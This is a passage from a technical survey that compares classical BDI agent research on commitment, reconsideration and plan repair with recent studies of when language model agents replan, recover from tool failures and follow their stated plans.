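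Cariani objects that the two sides of the rule are poor estimates of value. The rule leaves out how close any new holes are and, in versions of the game where holes differ in points, how much they are worth. It also makes an agent near the edge of the grid more committed than one in the middle, because the average distance is greater there. He would have the agent reconsider when an alternative is much better on any single feature it can observe almost for free:

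```
feature(alternative) − feature(current plan) > threshold for that feature
```

A new hole would trigger deliberation if it were worth many more points or were much closer. This rule would have caught the kind of opportunity that Milou's program missed. However, Cariani has not tested it in simulation, and someone still has to choose the features and thresholds.

### Working out every decision in advance

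An agent that already knew the best action in every situation would never need to ask whether to reconsider. A Markov decision process describes a problem by listing the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for taking it. From this description, an algorithm can compute an optimal policy, which gives the best action in every state. If a hole disappears, the agent looks up the action for the new state.

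Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, used such policies to find out how much a BDI agent loses by relying on rules of thumb. On a grid of *n* by *n* squares, the agent can be in *n*² places and each square may or may not contain a hole, so the number of states is

*n*² × 2^(*n*²).

A 4-by-4 grid has about a million states, a 5-by-5 grid has 839 million, and a 7-by-7 grid has more than 10¹⁶, which is far too many to solve exactly. Simari and Parsons therefore simplified the problem, for instance by having the agent consider only the three nearest holes, or by combining solutions for four overlapping 4-by-4 grids.

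On the 7-by-7 grid, the best of these approximations beat Schut's adaptive BDI agent, even when the BDI agent could plan instantly. On a 20-by-20 grid, the BDI agent did far better than the approximations in slowly changing worlds and never worse in fast-changing ones, even though it now had to spend two steps on each plan. It could consider the whole grid, while the approximate policies covered only a few holes or the nearby squares. Simari and Parsons call these results preliminary, and better approximations would change the point at which the BDI agent starts to do better.

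Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons also used a Markov decision process for the narrower choice between deliberating and acting. Van Zee and Icard later studied the same choice for an agent whose decision process changes over time, so an earlier policy can become outdated.

### What a language model agent would need

A language model agent deliberates by writing out alternatives and comparing them, which can take many tokens. Checking whether its plan still holds could take far fewer. The model might simply answer yes or no, or ordinary code might compare the plan's assumptions with the latest tool results.

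The check must also be reliable enough for the agent to gain by acting on it. In the worked example, suppose a better plan exists 10 percent of the time and a signal goes off in 90 percent of those cases. If it also goes off in 10 percent of the other cases, half of its alarms are genuine, and the agent gains on average by deliberating after an alarm. If it goes off in 50 percent of the other cases, only one alarm in six is genuine. That is exactly the break-even point, so the agent gains nothing on average by responding to the signal.

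The classical work therefore predicts that a language model agent needs a reliable, easily computed signal that its plan is out of date to use its computation well. A good test would compare an agent that replans on the signal with one that replans equally often at random times. If the second does just as well, the signal isn't helping. Goel and colleagues' results with a kitchen agent that replanned when its partner contradicted its estimate are encouraging, but their study didn't include this comparison.

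### Looking for early commitment inside the model

An agent may fail to reconsider because it settled on one interpretation of its task early. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires an agent to search for and combine facts. The model attempted each question ten times, with some randomness in its choices.

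Their measure, representational commitment, is the average similarity between the hidden states of different runs at the same step. If the ten runs are in nearly the same state at step 4, the agent counts as having settled. Mehta and Datta compared this with the variation in the number of steps between runs, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Questions with more similar hidden states varied less in their number of steps, with a correlation of −0.35. They found the same pattern in two other models, and a stronger one on a second benchmark.

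Much of this arises because runs that retrieve the same documents are likely to have similar hidden states and to continue in similar ways. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variability better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63, and after Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states added nothing to the prediction. The original correlation was also close to zero on the harder half of the questions.

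The measure also could not distinguish good commitment from bad. Average similarity was 0.90 on questions that the agent usually got right and 0.93 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Mehta and Datta reserve the term "premature" for commitment that prevents a useful revision, and they did not observe an agent rejecting evidence that should have led it to revise.

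The measure also takes too much computation to serve as a routine check on whether to reconsider a plan. A monitor that used three partial runs could usually tell the most variable fifth of the questions from the least variable fifth. But three runs of four steps each take about 12 steps, roughly the length of one complete run on this benchmark. The monitor also needs access to the model's hidden states. It may still be useful for deciding which questions deserve more attempts or human review, as Mehta and Datta suggest.

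### Telling an agent to commit

Mehta and Datta also tested whether an instruction could make the agent commit. They compared three versions with the same history up to step 3. At that step, the first received a prompt telling the agent to choose a reasoning strategy, state it and follow through without starting over. The second received filler text of about the same length, which told the agent to continue as it normally would. The third received no added text.

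| | No addition | Filler | Commitment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability in number of steps | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Share of runs with a unique sequence of actions | 0.250 | 0.295 | 0.223 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The commitment prompt reduced variability by 28 percent compared with the filler. Compared with no added text, the reduction was 15 percent, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The filler's instruction to proceed "in whatever way seems most appropriate" may have encouraged variety and so accounted for part of the 28 percent reduction. There was no evidence that the commitment prompt improved accuracy.

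The agent already answered 89 of the 100 questions correctly in most of its runs without the prompt, which left little room for improvement. It consistently gave the same wrong answer to four questions, and still got all four wrong with the prompt. Accuracy tended to fall slightly where the prompt reduced variability most. Mehta and Datta advise against using the prompt as a general remedy because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

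In classical terms, the prompt makes an agent bolder but does not specify when boldness is appropriate. The Tileworld results give little reason to expect this to improve answers, because the questions do not change while the agent thinks. Commitment might still have saved time or tokens, but the trial compared only variability and accuracy.

### Training agents to decide when to plan

In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), Paglieri and colleagues trained language models to choose at each step between writing a new plan and continuing with the old one. They found that planning before every action took a lot of computation and made agents worse at long tasks, while agents that never planned were also limited. They first trained the models on synthetic examples of agents planning at some steps and not at others, then used reinforcement learning to refine the choice in Crafter, a survival game in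 which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. The trained agents learned from less experience and achieved more complex goals. They could also follow plans written by people, which helped them accomplish more than they could alone.

The paper weighs the cost of planning against the improvement expected from a new plan, much as Russell and Wefald did. The trained model does not have to calculate either, because reinforcement learning makes it more likely to plan at moments similar to those where planning led to higher rewards. Schneider and colleagues trained agents in a similar way, on games that kept moving while the agent was thinking, so an agent that thought for too long lost points.

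This resembles bounded optimality, another approach from the classical period, which Schut and Wooldridge describe in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*. Bounded optimality is the search for the agent that performs best within its limits on time and computation. Such an agent need not calculate the value of each deliberation. Bratman similarly held that people can be rational in not reconsidering an intention, even without reflection, if this comes from a habit that is reasonable to have.

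Learned policies therefore do part of what the classical calculation was meant to do. They can balance the benefits and drawbacks of planning on average, and choosing whether to plan takes far fewer tokens than writing a plan. But they are less transparent than Schut and Wooldridge's agent, whose estimate of the rate of change was a number that a designer could correct if the world sped up. Schut and Wooldridge hoped that later agents would learn this estimate by reinforcement learning, but the comparison between acting and deliberating would still have been written into the program. In a trained language model, both the estimate and the comparison are part of the weights, and a habit that suits the training tasks may be wrong for an environment that changes faster or slower.

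A higher score also does not show that an agent plans at the right moments, because if planning at every step is harmful, a model could improve just by learning to plan less often. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could copy the agent's run at each step and force the copy to write a new plan. If the new plan differs from the old one by more than the model's plans normally vary, and the original agent chose not to plan, the agent missed a change. If the agent did plan and nothing important changed, it wasted effort. Running both the original and the copy to the end would also measure how much the new plan improved the result, which the optimality condition leaves out.

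## Repairing, replacing or abandoning a broken plan

An agent whose plan has stopped working can repair the part that failed, write a new plan or give up the goal. A BDI interpreter uses a fixed rule to choose, while most harnesses leave the choice to the language model.

### Failure in an AgentSpeak program

Anand Rao, who had worked out the logic of commitment strategies with Georgeff, introduced the programming language AgentSpeak in 1996. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) describes an AgentSpeak program as a set of initial beliefs and a plan library. Each plan has a trigger (the event it responds to), a context (a condition on the agent's beliefs) and a body (a list of actions and subgoals). A plan is relevant to an event if its trigger matches, and applicable if its context also holds. The interpreter picks one of the applicable plans.

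A small library for the delivery robot might look like this:

```
@carry_up   +!deliver(P, Room) : carrying(P)
            <- !reach(floor2); drive_to(Room); hand_over(P).

@by_porter  +!deliver(P, Room) : carrying(P) & porter_nearby
            <- give_to_porter(P, Room).

@by_lift    +!reach(floor2) : lift_working
            <- drive_to(lift); ride_to(floor2).

@by_ramp    +!reach(floor2) : ramp_open
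            <- drive_to(ramp); drive_up(ramp).
```

The trigger `+!deliver(P, Room)` means the agent has acquired the goal of delivering parcel P to a room. The context follows the colon, and the body follows the arrow. An exclamation mark inside a body sets a subgoal.

Suppose the robot is on the ground floor with the parcel. It believes that the lift works and the ramp is open, and it sees no porter.

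| Goal | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | `carry_up` | Sets the subgoal of reaching the second floor |
| Reach the second floor | `by_lift` | The lift doors stay shut, so the plan fails |
| Reach the second floor | `by_ramp` | A gate blocks the ramp, so this plan fails too |
| Deliver the parcel | `carry_up` | Fails, because no plan is left for its subgoal |
| Deliver the parcel | `by_porter` | A porter is now nearby and takes the parcel |

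As in PRS, the interpreter doesn't choose a way to the second floor until the robot gets to that step. When the lift fails, the interpreter tries another plan for the same subgoal. The failure passes up to the delivery once both plans for reaching the second floor have failed. If the porter had refused the parcel, the delivery would have failed as well, and the robot would have given up on it. A simple BDI program treats a goal as impossible when it has run out of plans for achieving it.

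*Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (2017) writes the rule as P₁ ▷ P₂, which means the agent tries P₁ first, then P₂ if P₁ fails. Not every interpreter does this automatically. In Jason, a widely used version of AgentSpeak, programmers write a plan that responds to the failure.

This rule recovers the agent's goal but not the failed action. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) notes that work on BDI agents had concentrated on how a failed plan affects the agent's goals and had not explored recovering the failed action. If the lift doors had only stuck for a moment, the robot would still have driven to the ramp, because its plan library has no instruction to press the button again.

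### Goals that the agent can check

In the library above, a goal only triggers a plan, and the agent counts the goal as achieved when a plan for it finishes. Once the porter has taken the parcel, `by_porter` is complete and the robot drops the delivery goal, even if the porter then leaves the parcel in the mailroom.

A declarative goal also states what the agent wants to be true. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026), each plan has a trigger, a context, a body and a goal condition, and the agent has achieved the goal when its beliefs make this condition true. With the condition "the parcel is in room 214", the robot would keep the delivery as a goal after giving the parcel to the porter, and could check on it later. It would also stop early if somebody took the parcel off its tray at the lift and delivered it. The program therefore includes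 Cohen and Levesque's first condition for dropping a goal, that the agent believes *p* is true.

Checking whether the goal has already been achieved matters most just after a plan fails, because the plan may have achieved it anyway. For example, a payment tool might time out after the payment has gone through, and an agent that tries again will pay twice. A language model agent can make the same check by querying the payment service for the transaction's status, but most harnesses have no code that requires it to.

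### Repair that follows dependencies

Passing a failure upward works when an action reports that it has failed, but a change in the world can also undermine steps that have not failed yet. To find those steps, the agent needs a record of what each one depends on.

Truth maintenance systems, which date from the 1970s, keep such a record for beliefs. They store each conclusion with the beliefs that justify it, and withdraw the conclusion when that justification no longer holds. Wray and Laird (2011), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, pointed out that this is not enough for an agent that divides its task into subtasks. Such an agent also needs assumptions that persist without a justification, such as a running count, and a change higher up in the task can make these wrong.

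The example comes from TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated military aircraft. A pilot agent counts the aircraft in its area, finds that enemy planes outnumber friendly ones, and chooses a defensive attack. If an enemy plane then flees and the numbers become equal, the agent should switch to an offensive attack. But it stores its count as an assumption, so the truth maintenance system leaves the count in place and the agent continues with the wrong tactic. Programmers could write a rule for each such case, but they would have to foresee every interaction among TacAir-Soar's more than 450 subtasks, which were sometimes nested more than ten deep.

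Wray and Laird's solution, Dynamic Hierarchical Justification, records which higher-level facts each subtask relies on. If one of these facts changes, the architecture removes the subtask and all its assumptions but leaves the rest of the task unchanged. The agent then works out the subtask again from the current situation. Some of the removed conclusions may still have been correct, so the agent repeats a little work, but it avoids acting on an outdated assumption.

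### Repair against replanning

Both of these methods keep as much of the old plan as they can. Researchers in automated planning have studied whether this saves effort since the 1990s. Nebel and Koehler proved in 1995 that reusing an old plan is, in the worst case, no easier than planning from scratch. It can be strictly harder if the program has to keep as much of the old plan as possible.

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues ran experiments comparing plan repair with replanning in 2006. They introduced a measure, plan stability, based on the distance between the old plan and its replacement, and argued that stability is valuable because observers and cooperating agents rely on predictable plans. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, cites their results from one planning domain, where repair changed 8.9 percent of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning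 changed 66.0 percent. Repair's advantage grew with problem size. The 1995 proof is about the hardest possible cases, so these results do not contradict it.

### A threshold model

Tewari's November 2026 paper turns these ideas into a mathematical model of when an agent should repair, replace or abandon a broken plan. Tewari is the sole author and works at an investment firm. The paper includes no experiments with deployed agents, so it offers predictions rather than evidence about how agents behave.

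In the model, a disruption damages a share *d* of the plan, and the agent compares three payoffs:

```
repair   =  V − loss of quality(d) − cost of repair(d) − σ × changes(d)
replan   =  V − cost of a new plan                     − σ × changes
abandon  =  W
```

*V* is the value of the best plan still available, and *W* is the value of doing something else, such as handing the task to a person. The stability penalty σ is the burden that each unit of change puts on the people or agents who rely on the plan. As the damage gets deeper, repair takes more work, changes more of the plan and gives a worse result, while the benefit of replanning stays the same. The best policy is therefore to repair damage below some threshold and replan above it. If a new plan would be worth less than *W*, the agent should never replan, but should repair shallow damage and abandon the goal once repair is also worth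 less than *W*.

In Tewari's illustrative example, a new plan has a cost of 3, and a repair has a combined cost and quality loss of 6*d*^1.2 + 8*d*^1.5, where *d* is the damaged fraction of the plan. If the stability penalty σ is zero, the agent should switch from repairing to replanning when about 32 percent of the plan is damaged. For a plan of 30 actions, a σ of 0.25 raises that threshold to about 65 percent, and the agent should never replan if σ is above 0.67.

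An action counts as damaged if it is broken or if it depends, directly or indirectly, on a broken action. Let *r*(*a*) be the number of actions that depend on action *a*. If *a* breaks, the agent has to recheck 1 + *r*(*a*) actions. If each of the plan's *n* actions is equally likely to break, the average number to recheck is

1 + [*r*(*a*₁) + … + *r*(*a*ₙ)] / *n* = 1 + *R*(*G*)/*n*,

where *G* is the graph of dependencies and *R*(*G*) is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other.

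In a single chain of twelve actions, eleven depend on the first, ten on the second, and so on down to none on the last, for a total of 66 dependencies. An action and those that depend on it therefore number 1 + 66/12 = 6.5 on average. If the plan instead consists of three separate chains of four, each chain has 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 dependencies, for a total of 18, and the average is 1 + 18/12 = 2.5 actions.

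With a threshold of 32 percent, an agent with a twelve-action plan should replan when it has to recheck four or more actions. This applies to nine of the twelve possible breakages in the single chain, but only three in the three short chains.

The formula gives an upper limit on the damage, because the agent may find a substitute for the broken action. When the lift fails in the parcel example, driving to room 214 and handing over the parcel both count as damaged, since they depend on reaching the second floor. But if the ramp had been open, the robot could have taken it and still carried out both steps as planned. A plan library organised around subgoals makes such substitutes easy to find, so repair may be a better option than the formula suggests.

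The model also covers repeated disruptions. Tewari assumes that each repair makes the plan harder to maintain, so starting again may become better after enough repairs. He also shows that measuring the damage is worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision. An agent that knows its plans usually break badly, for example, might as well replan every time. His numerical checks of the mathematics, which include 1.6 million evaluations, found no violations of these results, but they did not test his assumptions.

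The classical work and the model together predict that when a language model agent's plan breaks, repairing it will preserve more of the plan than replanning. They also predict that repair will succeed about as often as replanning when the damage is shallow, but less often when it is deep. If one strategy succeeded most often at every depth, the model would be a poor guide to these agents.

### When a tool fails

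An agent cannot choose between repair and replanning until it knows something has gone wrong. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Tools Fail* with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks in which they made tools fail at chosen points. Some failures produced an error message, and others a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. Each type could be temporary or permanent. The agent should retry after a temporary failure, find another route after a permanent one, and stop if there is no other route.

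The table shows how often agents recovered, averaged over nine models that had been warned about possible tool failures.

| | Temporary failure | Permanent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong result | 28% | 18% |

The language models were good at retrying after an error message, the kind of recovery that BDI research had neglected. They were much worse at finding another way to reach the goal or stopping, even when the error message was clear. An AgentSpeak interpreter would do both automatically if its plan library contained the alternative plans.

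A BDI agent would not necessarily handle the wrong results better. Its interpreter would accept a negative stock count as readily as a language model does, unless a goal condition or some other check exposed the problem. Part of the language models' difficulty was that they weren't checking for wrong results. When a tool temporarily returned one, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75 percent of tasks without the warning and 43.25 percent with it.

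Zhu and colleagues also varied how many alternatives each task offered. Agents recovered best when another tool could directly replace the broken one. They did worse when there was no alternative, and worse still as the alternatives spread over several interacting branches. Among the open-weight models, larger ones were much better at completing tasks without failures but only slightly better at recovering from them.

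### New plans for web agents

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, described earlier, gave agents an explicit choice between repair and replanning. After each subgoal, a language model checked whether the agent had achieved it, much as an interpreter checks a declarative goal. If the agent kept failing, the model judged whether the plan could be saved. It then either continued from the last successful subgoal or discarded the plan and wrote a new one.

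One round of this raised the share of tasks completed as well as subgoal completion, even though the plans moved further from human ones. In plans written in ordinary language, the share of steps with no counterpart in the human plan rose from 29.4 to 35.0 percent. Plans written in PDDL, a formal planning language, gained no extra unmatched steps, but the share of human steps missing from them rose from 2.2 to 14.5 percent. The agent may have already completed some of those steps and so had no reason to plan them again.

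This shows that revising a plan can help, but not whether repair or replanning helps more, because the main results combine the two. The study also doesn't measure stability, since it compares the new plans with human plans and not with the agent's own earlier ones. In Tewari's model, a plan is sound until something disrupts it. The original plans here were partly guesses, so there may be less in them worth preserving.

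A better plan is of limited use if the agent can't carry it out. Even with plans written by people, the best of the three models succeeded on only 36.4 percent of tasks. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page, and it often repeated actions that had already failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was the worst at carrying out its plans, gained little from replanning.

### Changing a travel itinerary

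*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repair and replanning more directly. The researchers took travel itineraries that a customer had already accepted, then made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable. In 500 cases they removed one item, and in 125 of these no valid itinerary remained. In another 200 cases they removed two or three items at once, always leaving at least one valid itinerary.

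The full replanner ignored the old itinerary. A language model extracted the customer's requirements, and the constraint solver Z3 searched for a new itinerary that met them. The hierarchical repairer, IPyHOPPER, used no language model. It arranged the old itinerary as a tree of tasks, found the action that no longer worked, and replaced the plan for a task above it. If the result still failed, it moved up to a higher task, much as failure passes upward in AgentSpeak. The local editor was a language model that could add, replace or delete individual items over a limited number of rounds.

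The table gives results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model. Success includes correctly reporting that a case had no solution. The figures for how much of the itinerary survived cover only successful repairs.

| | Full replanning | Hierarchical repair | Local editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, one item removed | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| Itinerary preserved, one item removed | 65% | 93% | 93% |
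| Success, several items removed | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Itinerary preserved, several items removed | 57% | 87% | 86% |

No strategy was best on every measure. When one item was missing, full replanning solved one more case than hierarchical repair, but it changed an average of 6.6 items, while repair changed one. When several items were missing, full replanning had the highest success rate with Gemini but succeeded less often than hierarchical repair with DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash.

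This matches the model's prediction that replanning will do better after deep damage, but the evidence is weak. Of the 200 harder cases, both methods solved 167, only replanning solved 19, and only repair solved 11, a difference that could easily be chance. Hierarchical repair also ran out of time in 12 cases, more than the eight-case gap between the methods, so a longer limit might have closed the gap. The benchmark is also not an independent test of the model, because Tewari's paper discusses it and places its results on a diagram of the model.

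The results fit the prediction about stability much better. Repair preserved far more of the itinerary than replanning did with every language model tested, even among cases that both methods solved. This is partly because Yuan and colleagues never asked the replanner to keep anything. They also warn that the three systems differed in their search limits, feedback and the options they could consider, so the results don't isolate the effect of repairing or replanning.

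The 125 impossible cases test whether an agent gives up when no plan can work. Hierarchical repair identified all of them. DeepSeek also identified all 125 when used as the local editor, but only 85 when used in the full replanner. Qwen did better in the replanner, where it identified 123, compared with 60 as the editor. Whether a model gave up correctly therefore depended heavily on the system around it, as Cheng and colleagues also found when they separated planners from executors.

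### Rolling back a research agent

Yuan and colleagues' repairer could use the itinerary's structure to find the broken parts. An agent doing open-ended research starts without such a structure, so it has to record one as it works. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records this structure for agents that search the web and write reports.

DeepRewind keeps a graph of the agent's sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, plans and draft passages, with links showing which items support or depend on others. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, a language model predicts how hard it would be to undo, and ordinary code blocks the conclusion if the risk is too high. If the agent accepts it and strong contrary evidence appears later, the code withdraws the conclusion and marks the plans and drafts that relied on it as out of date, but keeps findings that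 have independent support. The method comes directly from truth maintenance, but the older systems did not try to predict the risk of a conclusion.

Abaskohi and colleagues tested the parts separately, using GPT-4o on 100 research tasks from each of two benchmarks. The table shows how many of the reference findings appeared in the agent's reports on the first benchmark, DRBench, and how many of the conclusions the agent accepted were later contradicted by strong evidence.

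| | Reference findings included | Accepted conclusions later invalidated |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| Rollback only | 17.8% | 31.2% |
| Blocking only | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Both | 19.6% | 13.1% |

Rollback helped, but blocking risky conclusions helped more. With blocking in place, rollback added only 0.6 percentage points to the findings, about as much as the results varied from run to run. Rollback could do little to improve the last column, because that column counts every conclusion that later evidence invalidated, even if the agent later repaired the damage.

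Rollback also left outdated material in the plan or the draft when the graph lacked a link or gave it the wrong type. A truth maintenance system records a justification with each conclusion it draws, but DeepRewind has to reconstruct the dependencies from what a language model writes, and some of them appear only implicitly in later drafts. The classical method works with a language model agent, but its reliability depends on how completely the system records the agent's reasons. The study did not include an agent that discarded its work and started again, so it cannot show whether rollback is better than replanning.

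### If new plans cost almost nothing

Language models can write a plan in seconds. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the full replanner used about 900 to 1,600 tokens per case on average, while the language model that edited the old itinerary used 19,000 to 68,000. If planning takes so few tokens, saving effort no longer seems a good reason to keep an old plan.

In the limiting case of Tewari's model, where making a new plan uses no resources and the stability price is zero, the threshold for replanning is also zero, so the agent should write a new plan after every disturbance, however small. The only remaining reason to keep the old plan is that others rely on it. Cushing and Kambhampati argued informally in 2005 that the usual reasons for preserving a plan depend on the presence of other agents.

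However, the result requires new plans to be reliable as well as easy to produce. The basic model assumes that replanning always produces the best plan available, which language models often fail to do. An appendix to the paper allows for failure, which changes the conclusion. An agent whose new plans are often flawed has a reason to keep a plan that mostly works, even if nobody else is relying on it. For example, suppose that the best plan is worth 40, abandoning the goal is worth 20, and a free attempt at replanning succeeds 90 percent of the time. Replanning is then worth 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38 on average. Using the earlier example's figures for repair, and assuming that repairs always work, the agent should still repair its plan when up to about 24 percent of it is damaged.

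Even a short plan takes time to write, and such delays lowered the score in Tileworld. The model can count this delay as part of the effort of making a new plan, but then that effort is no longer close to zero.

An agent may also rely on its own plans, as Bratman argued that people do. If van Zee and colleagues' household robot changes its plan for dinner, it has to revise its plan for the shopping too. This would not be a problem for an agent that could see all its plans at once and rewrite them together without effort. A language model agent often can't, and its earlier decisions are then much like commitments to somebody else, because it may have left part of the work in files, in a summary of an earlier context or with other copies of itself.

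When people do rely on a plan, how they rely on it affects whether the agent should repair it or replan. If a traveller has to approve the whole itinerary again after any change, approval takes the same effort whether the agent changes one booking or nine. That effort is a reason to leave a working plan alone, but not a reason to prefer repair to replanning. Repair has the advantage when each change causes its own trouble, as when the traveller has arranged to meet someone at a particular hotel.

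Tewari recommends penalizing the agent for each change it makes to a plan, which would not require a separate repair procedure. A planner that can produce new plans with little computation could write several and keep the valid one closest to the original. Yuan and colleagues describe the closest valid itinerary as the ideal result, but none of the three systems they tested searches for it.

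## Whether agents carry out the plans they state

A BDI interpreter executes the intentions it stores, so a BDI agent can report what it is going to do by reading out part of its own program. The delivery robot's record that it will drive to the lift also makes it drive there. The robot may fail because the lift is broken, or switch between several intentions, but it cannot carry out a plan that isn't on its stack.

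Most language model agents only read their plans, with no interpreter to execute them. The classical account therefore predicts that agents will follow their plans only in part, and implies that when their actions match a plan, something other than the plan may have caused them. The prediction is wrong if agents follow a plan about as reliably as an interpreter does and change their actions when someone changes the plan.

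### Scoring a run against its plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu and colleagues measured how closely programming agents followed a plan in 21,120 runs. The agents used SWE-agent, a harness for fixing reported bugs in real software projects, with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small as the model. The standard plan in SWE-agent's prompt has four phases: navigate the code to find the bug (N), reproduce the bug with a new test (R), patch the code (P), and validate the patch with tests (V).

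A program labelled each action with its phase. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand and agreed with the program almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues then combined three scores:

```
phase compliance = planned phases that occur in the run / planned phases
order compliance = most phases that first occur in the planned order
                   / planned phases
phase fidelity   = planned phases / all phases in the plan or the run

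plan compliance  = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)
```

In one run, the plan was to read the code (N), reproduce the bug (R), edit the code (P) and validate the patch (V), in that order. The agent tried to reproduce the bug in steps 1 to 4, before reading the code in steps 5 to 7. It first edited the code at step 8 and first validated the patch at step 10. All four phases occur, so phase compliance is 4/4 = 1. Listed in the planned order, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence in this list is 1, 8, 10, which contains three of the four phases, so order compliance is 3/4. The agent did nothing outside the four phases, so phase fidelity is 4/4 = 1. Plan compliance is the geometric mean of these three scores, (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

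That agent failed to fix the bug despite its high score. Another failed run went straight from navigation to patching and ended without testing. It scores 0.5 for phase compliance, 0.5 for order compliance and 1 for fidelity, or 0.63 overall. Skipping a phase lowers two of the three scores, while doing the phases in the wrong order lowers only one. The measure also includes only the first time each phase occurs, so an agent that goes through the plan once and then edits the wrong files for fifty steps still scores 1.

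### Changing the plan

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small went through nearly all the phases in order but also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan did not mention. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easier bugs and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but skipped or reordered phases, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely.

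Some of this compliance did not depend on the plan being in the prompt. When Liu and colleagues removed it, Devstral-small still went through the same four phases in most runs, because the workflow it had learned in training happened to resemble the plan. GPT-5 mini also followed much of the planned workflow, while the DeepSeek models mostly just read the code and patched it.

Changing the plan is a better test of whether it controls the agent. One altered plan put patching the code before reproducing the bug. Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. DeepSeek-V3 often went directly from navigation to patching, as instructed, but it also did so without a plan.

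All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, and the number fell most for the DeepSeek models, although they had followed the plan less closely than the others. A plan can therefore help a language model agent that does not carry it out, which has no parallel in a BDI interpreter. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan keeps the model's step-by-step reasoning focused on the goal, since without it the DeepSeek models tended to settle on a patch too early.

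Agents generally did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. When the plan omitted only the bug-reproduction phase, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently and fixed fewer of them than they did without a plan. The incomplete plan seems to have led them to skip a useful step that they would otherwise have taken without being told to.

The harm varied in size, and not all of it came from following the plan. DeepSeek-V3 lost little when the plan omitted validation, a step it tended to skip anyway. DeepSeek-R1 did very badly with the plan that omitted reproduction, but in 349 runs it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format. The same fault appeared in 413 runs when the only change was a request to summarise the work at the end, so this model may simply have been sensitive to any change in the prompt.

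Each model also had between 4 and 16 bugs that it fixed consistently only without the plan. In these cases, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept trying to make its patch pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, possibly because it had seen the solution in training.

### Reminders and harder tasks

As a run gets longer, the plan at the start of the context competes with a growing number of error messages and file contents. Liu and colleagues therefore tried reinserting the standard plan every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs, but plan compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3. For the other three, the reminders may have helped mainly by keeping the agent on the task, much as reminders reduce goal drift, rather than by enforcing the order of the phases. Liu and colleagues report that agents with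 reminders were less likely to wander into unrelated directories, an improvement the compliance score might not capture.

A harness can also give the model its plan on every call. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the model writes and updates its plan with a tool, and the harness stores the plan outside the transcript. The harness inserts only the current version into each call, so old copies don't build up. Like a BDI agent's intention store, this keeps a single current plan, but the model can still read that plan and do something else.

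Compliance was 13 percent lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that models are less likely to have seen in training. Agents spent most of their effort going back and forth between navigation and patching, and often did not reach validation. The comparison covers only 31 bugs, because Liu and colleagues excluded any that no model could fix with the standard plan. It also cannot show how much of the drop is due to difficulty and how much to unfamiliarity. On the main benchmark, GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely when the bug was harder.

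### Plans that agents write themselves

SWE-agent's plan came from the harness's designers, and an agent might follow a plan more closely if it wrote the plan itself for the task. Oota and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks by giving a model's own plan back to it as text. The share of runs that carried out every stated step in order ranged from 12.1 percent (Gemma-4-26B on software bugs) to 67.9 percent (DeepSeek-V4-Flash on WebArena's web tasks). The table gives the percentages for a third model, Qwen3.6-35B, by plan length.

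| Benchmark | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |

Much of the decline occurs because a run counts as failed if the agent misses even one step. An agent with a 77 percent chance of carrying out each step at its place in the plan would complete a plan of 4.5 steps, the middle of the second column, in 0.77^4.5 or about 31 percent of runs. It would complete 18 percent of runs with 6.5 steps and 10 percent with nine. These figures are close to the Mind2Web row, so agents on that benchmark may have been just as likely to follow each step in longer plans. The decline was steeper on ALFWorld, perhaps because agents had only 24 actions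 to finish.

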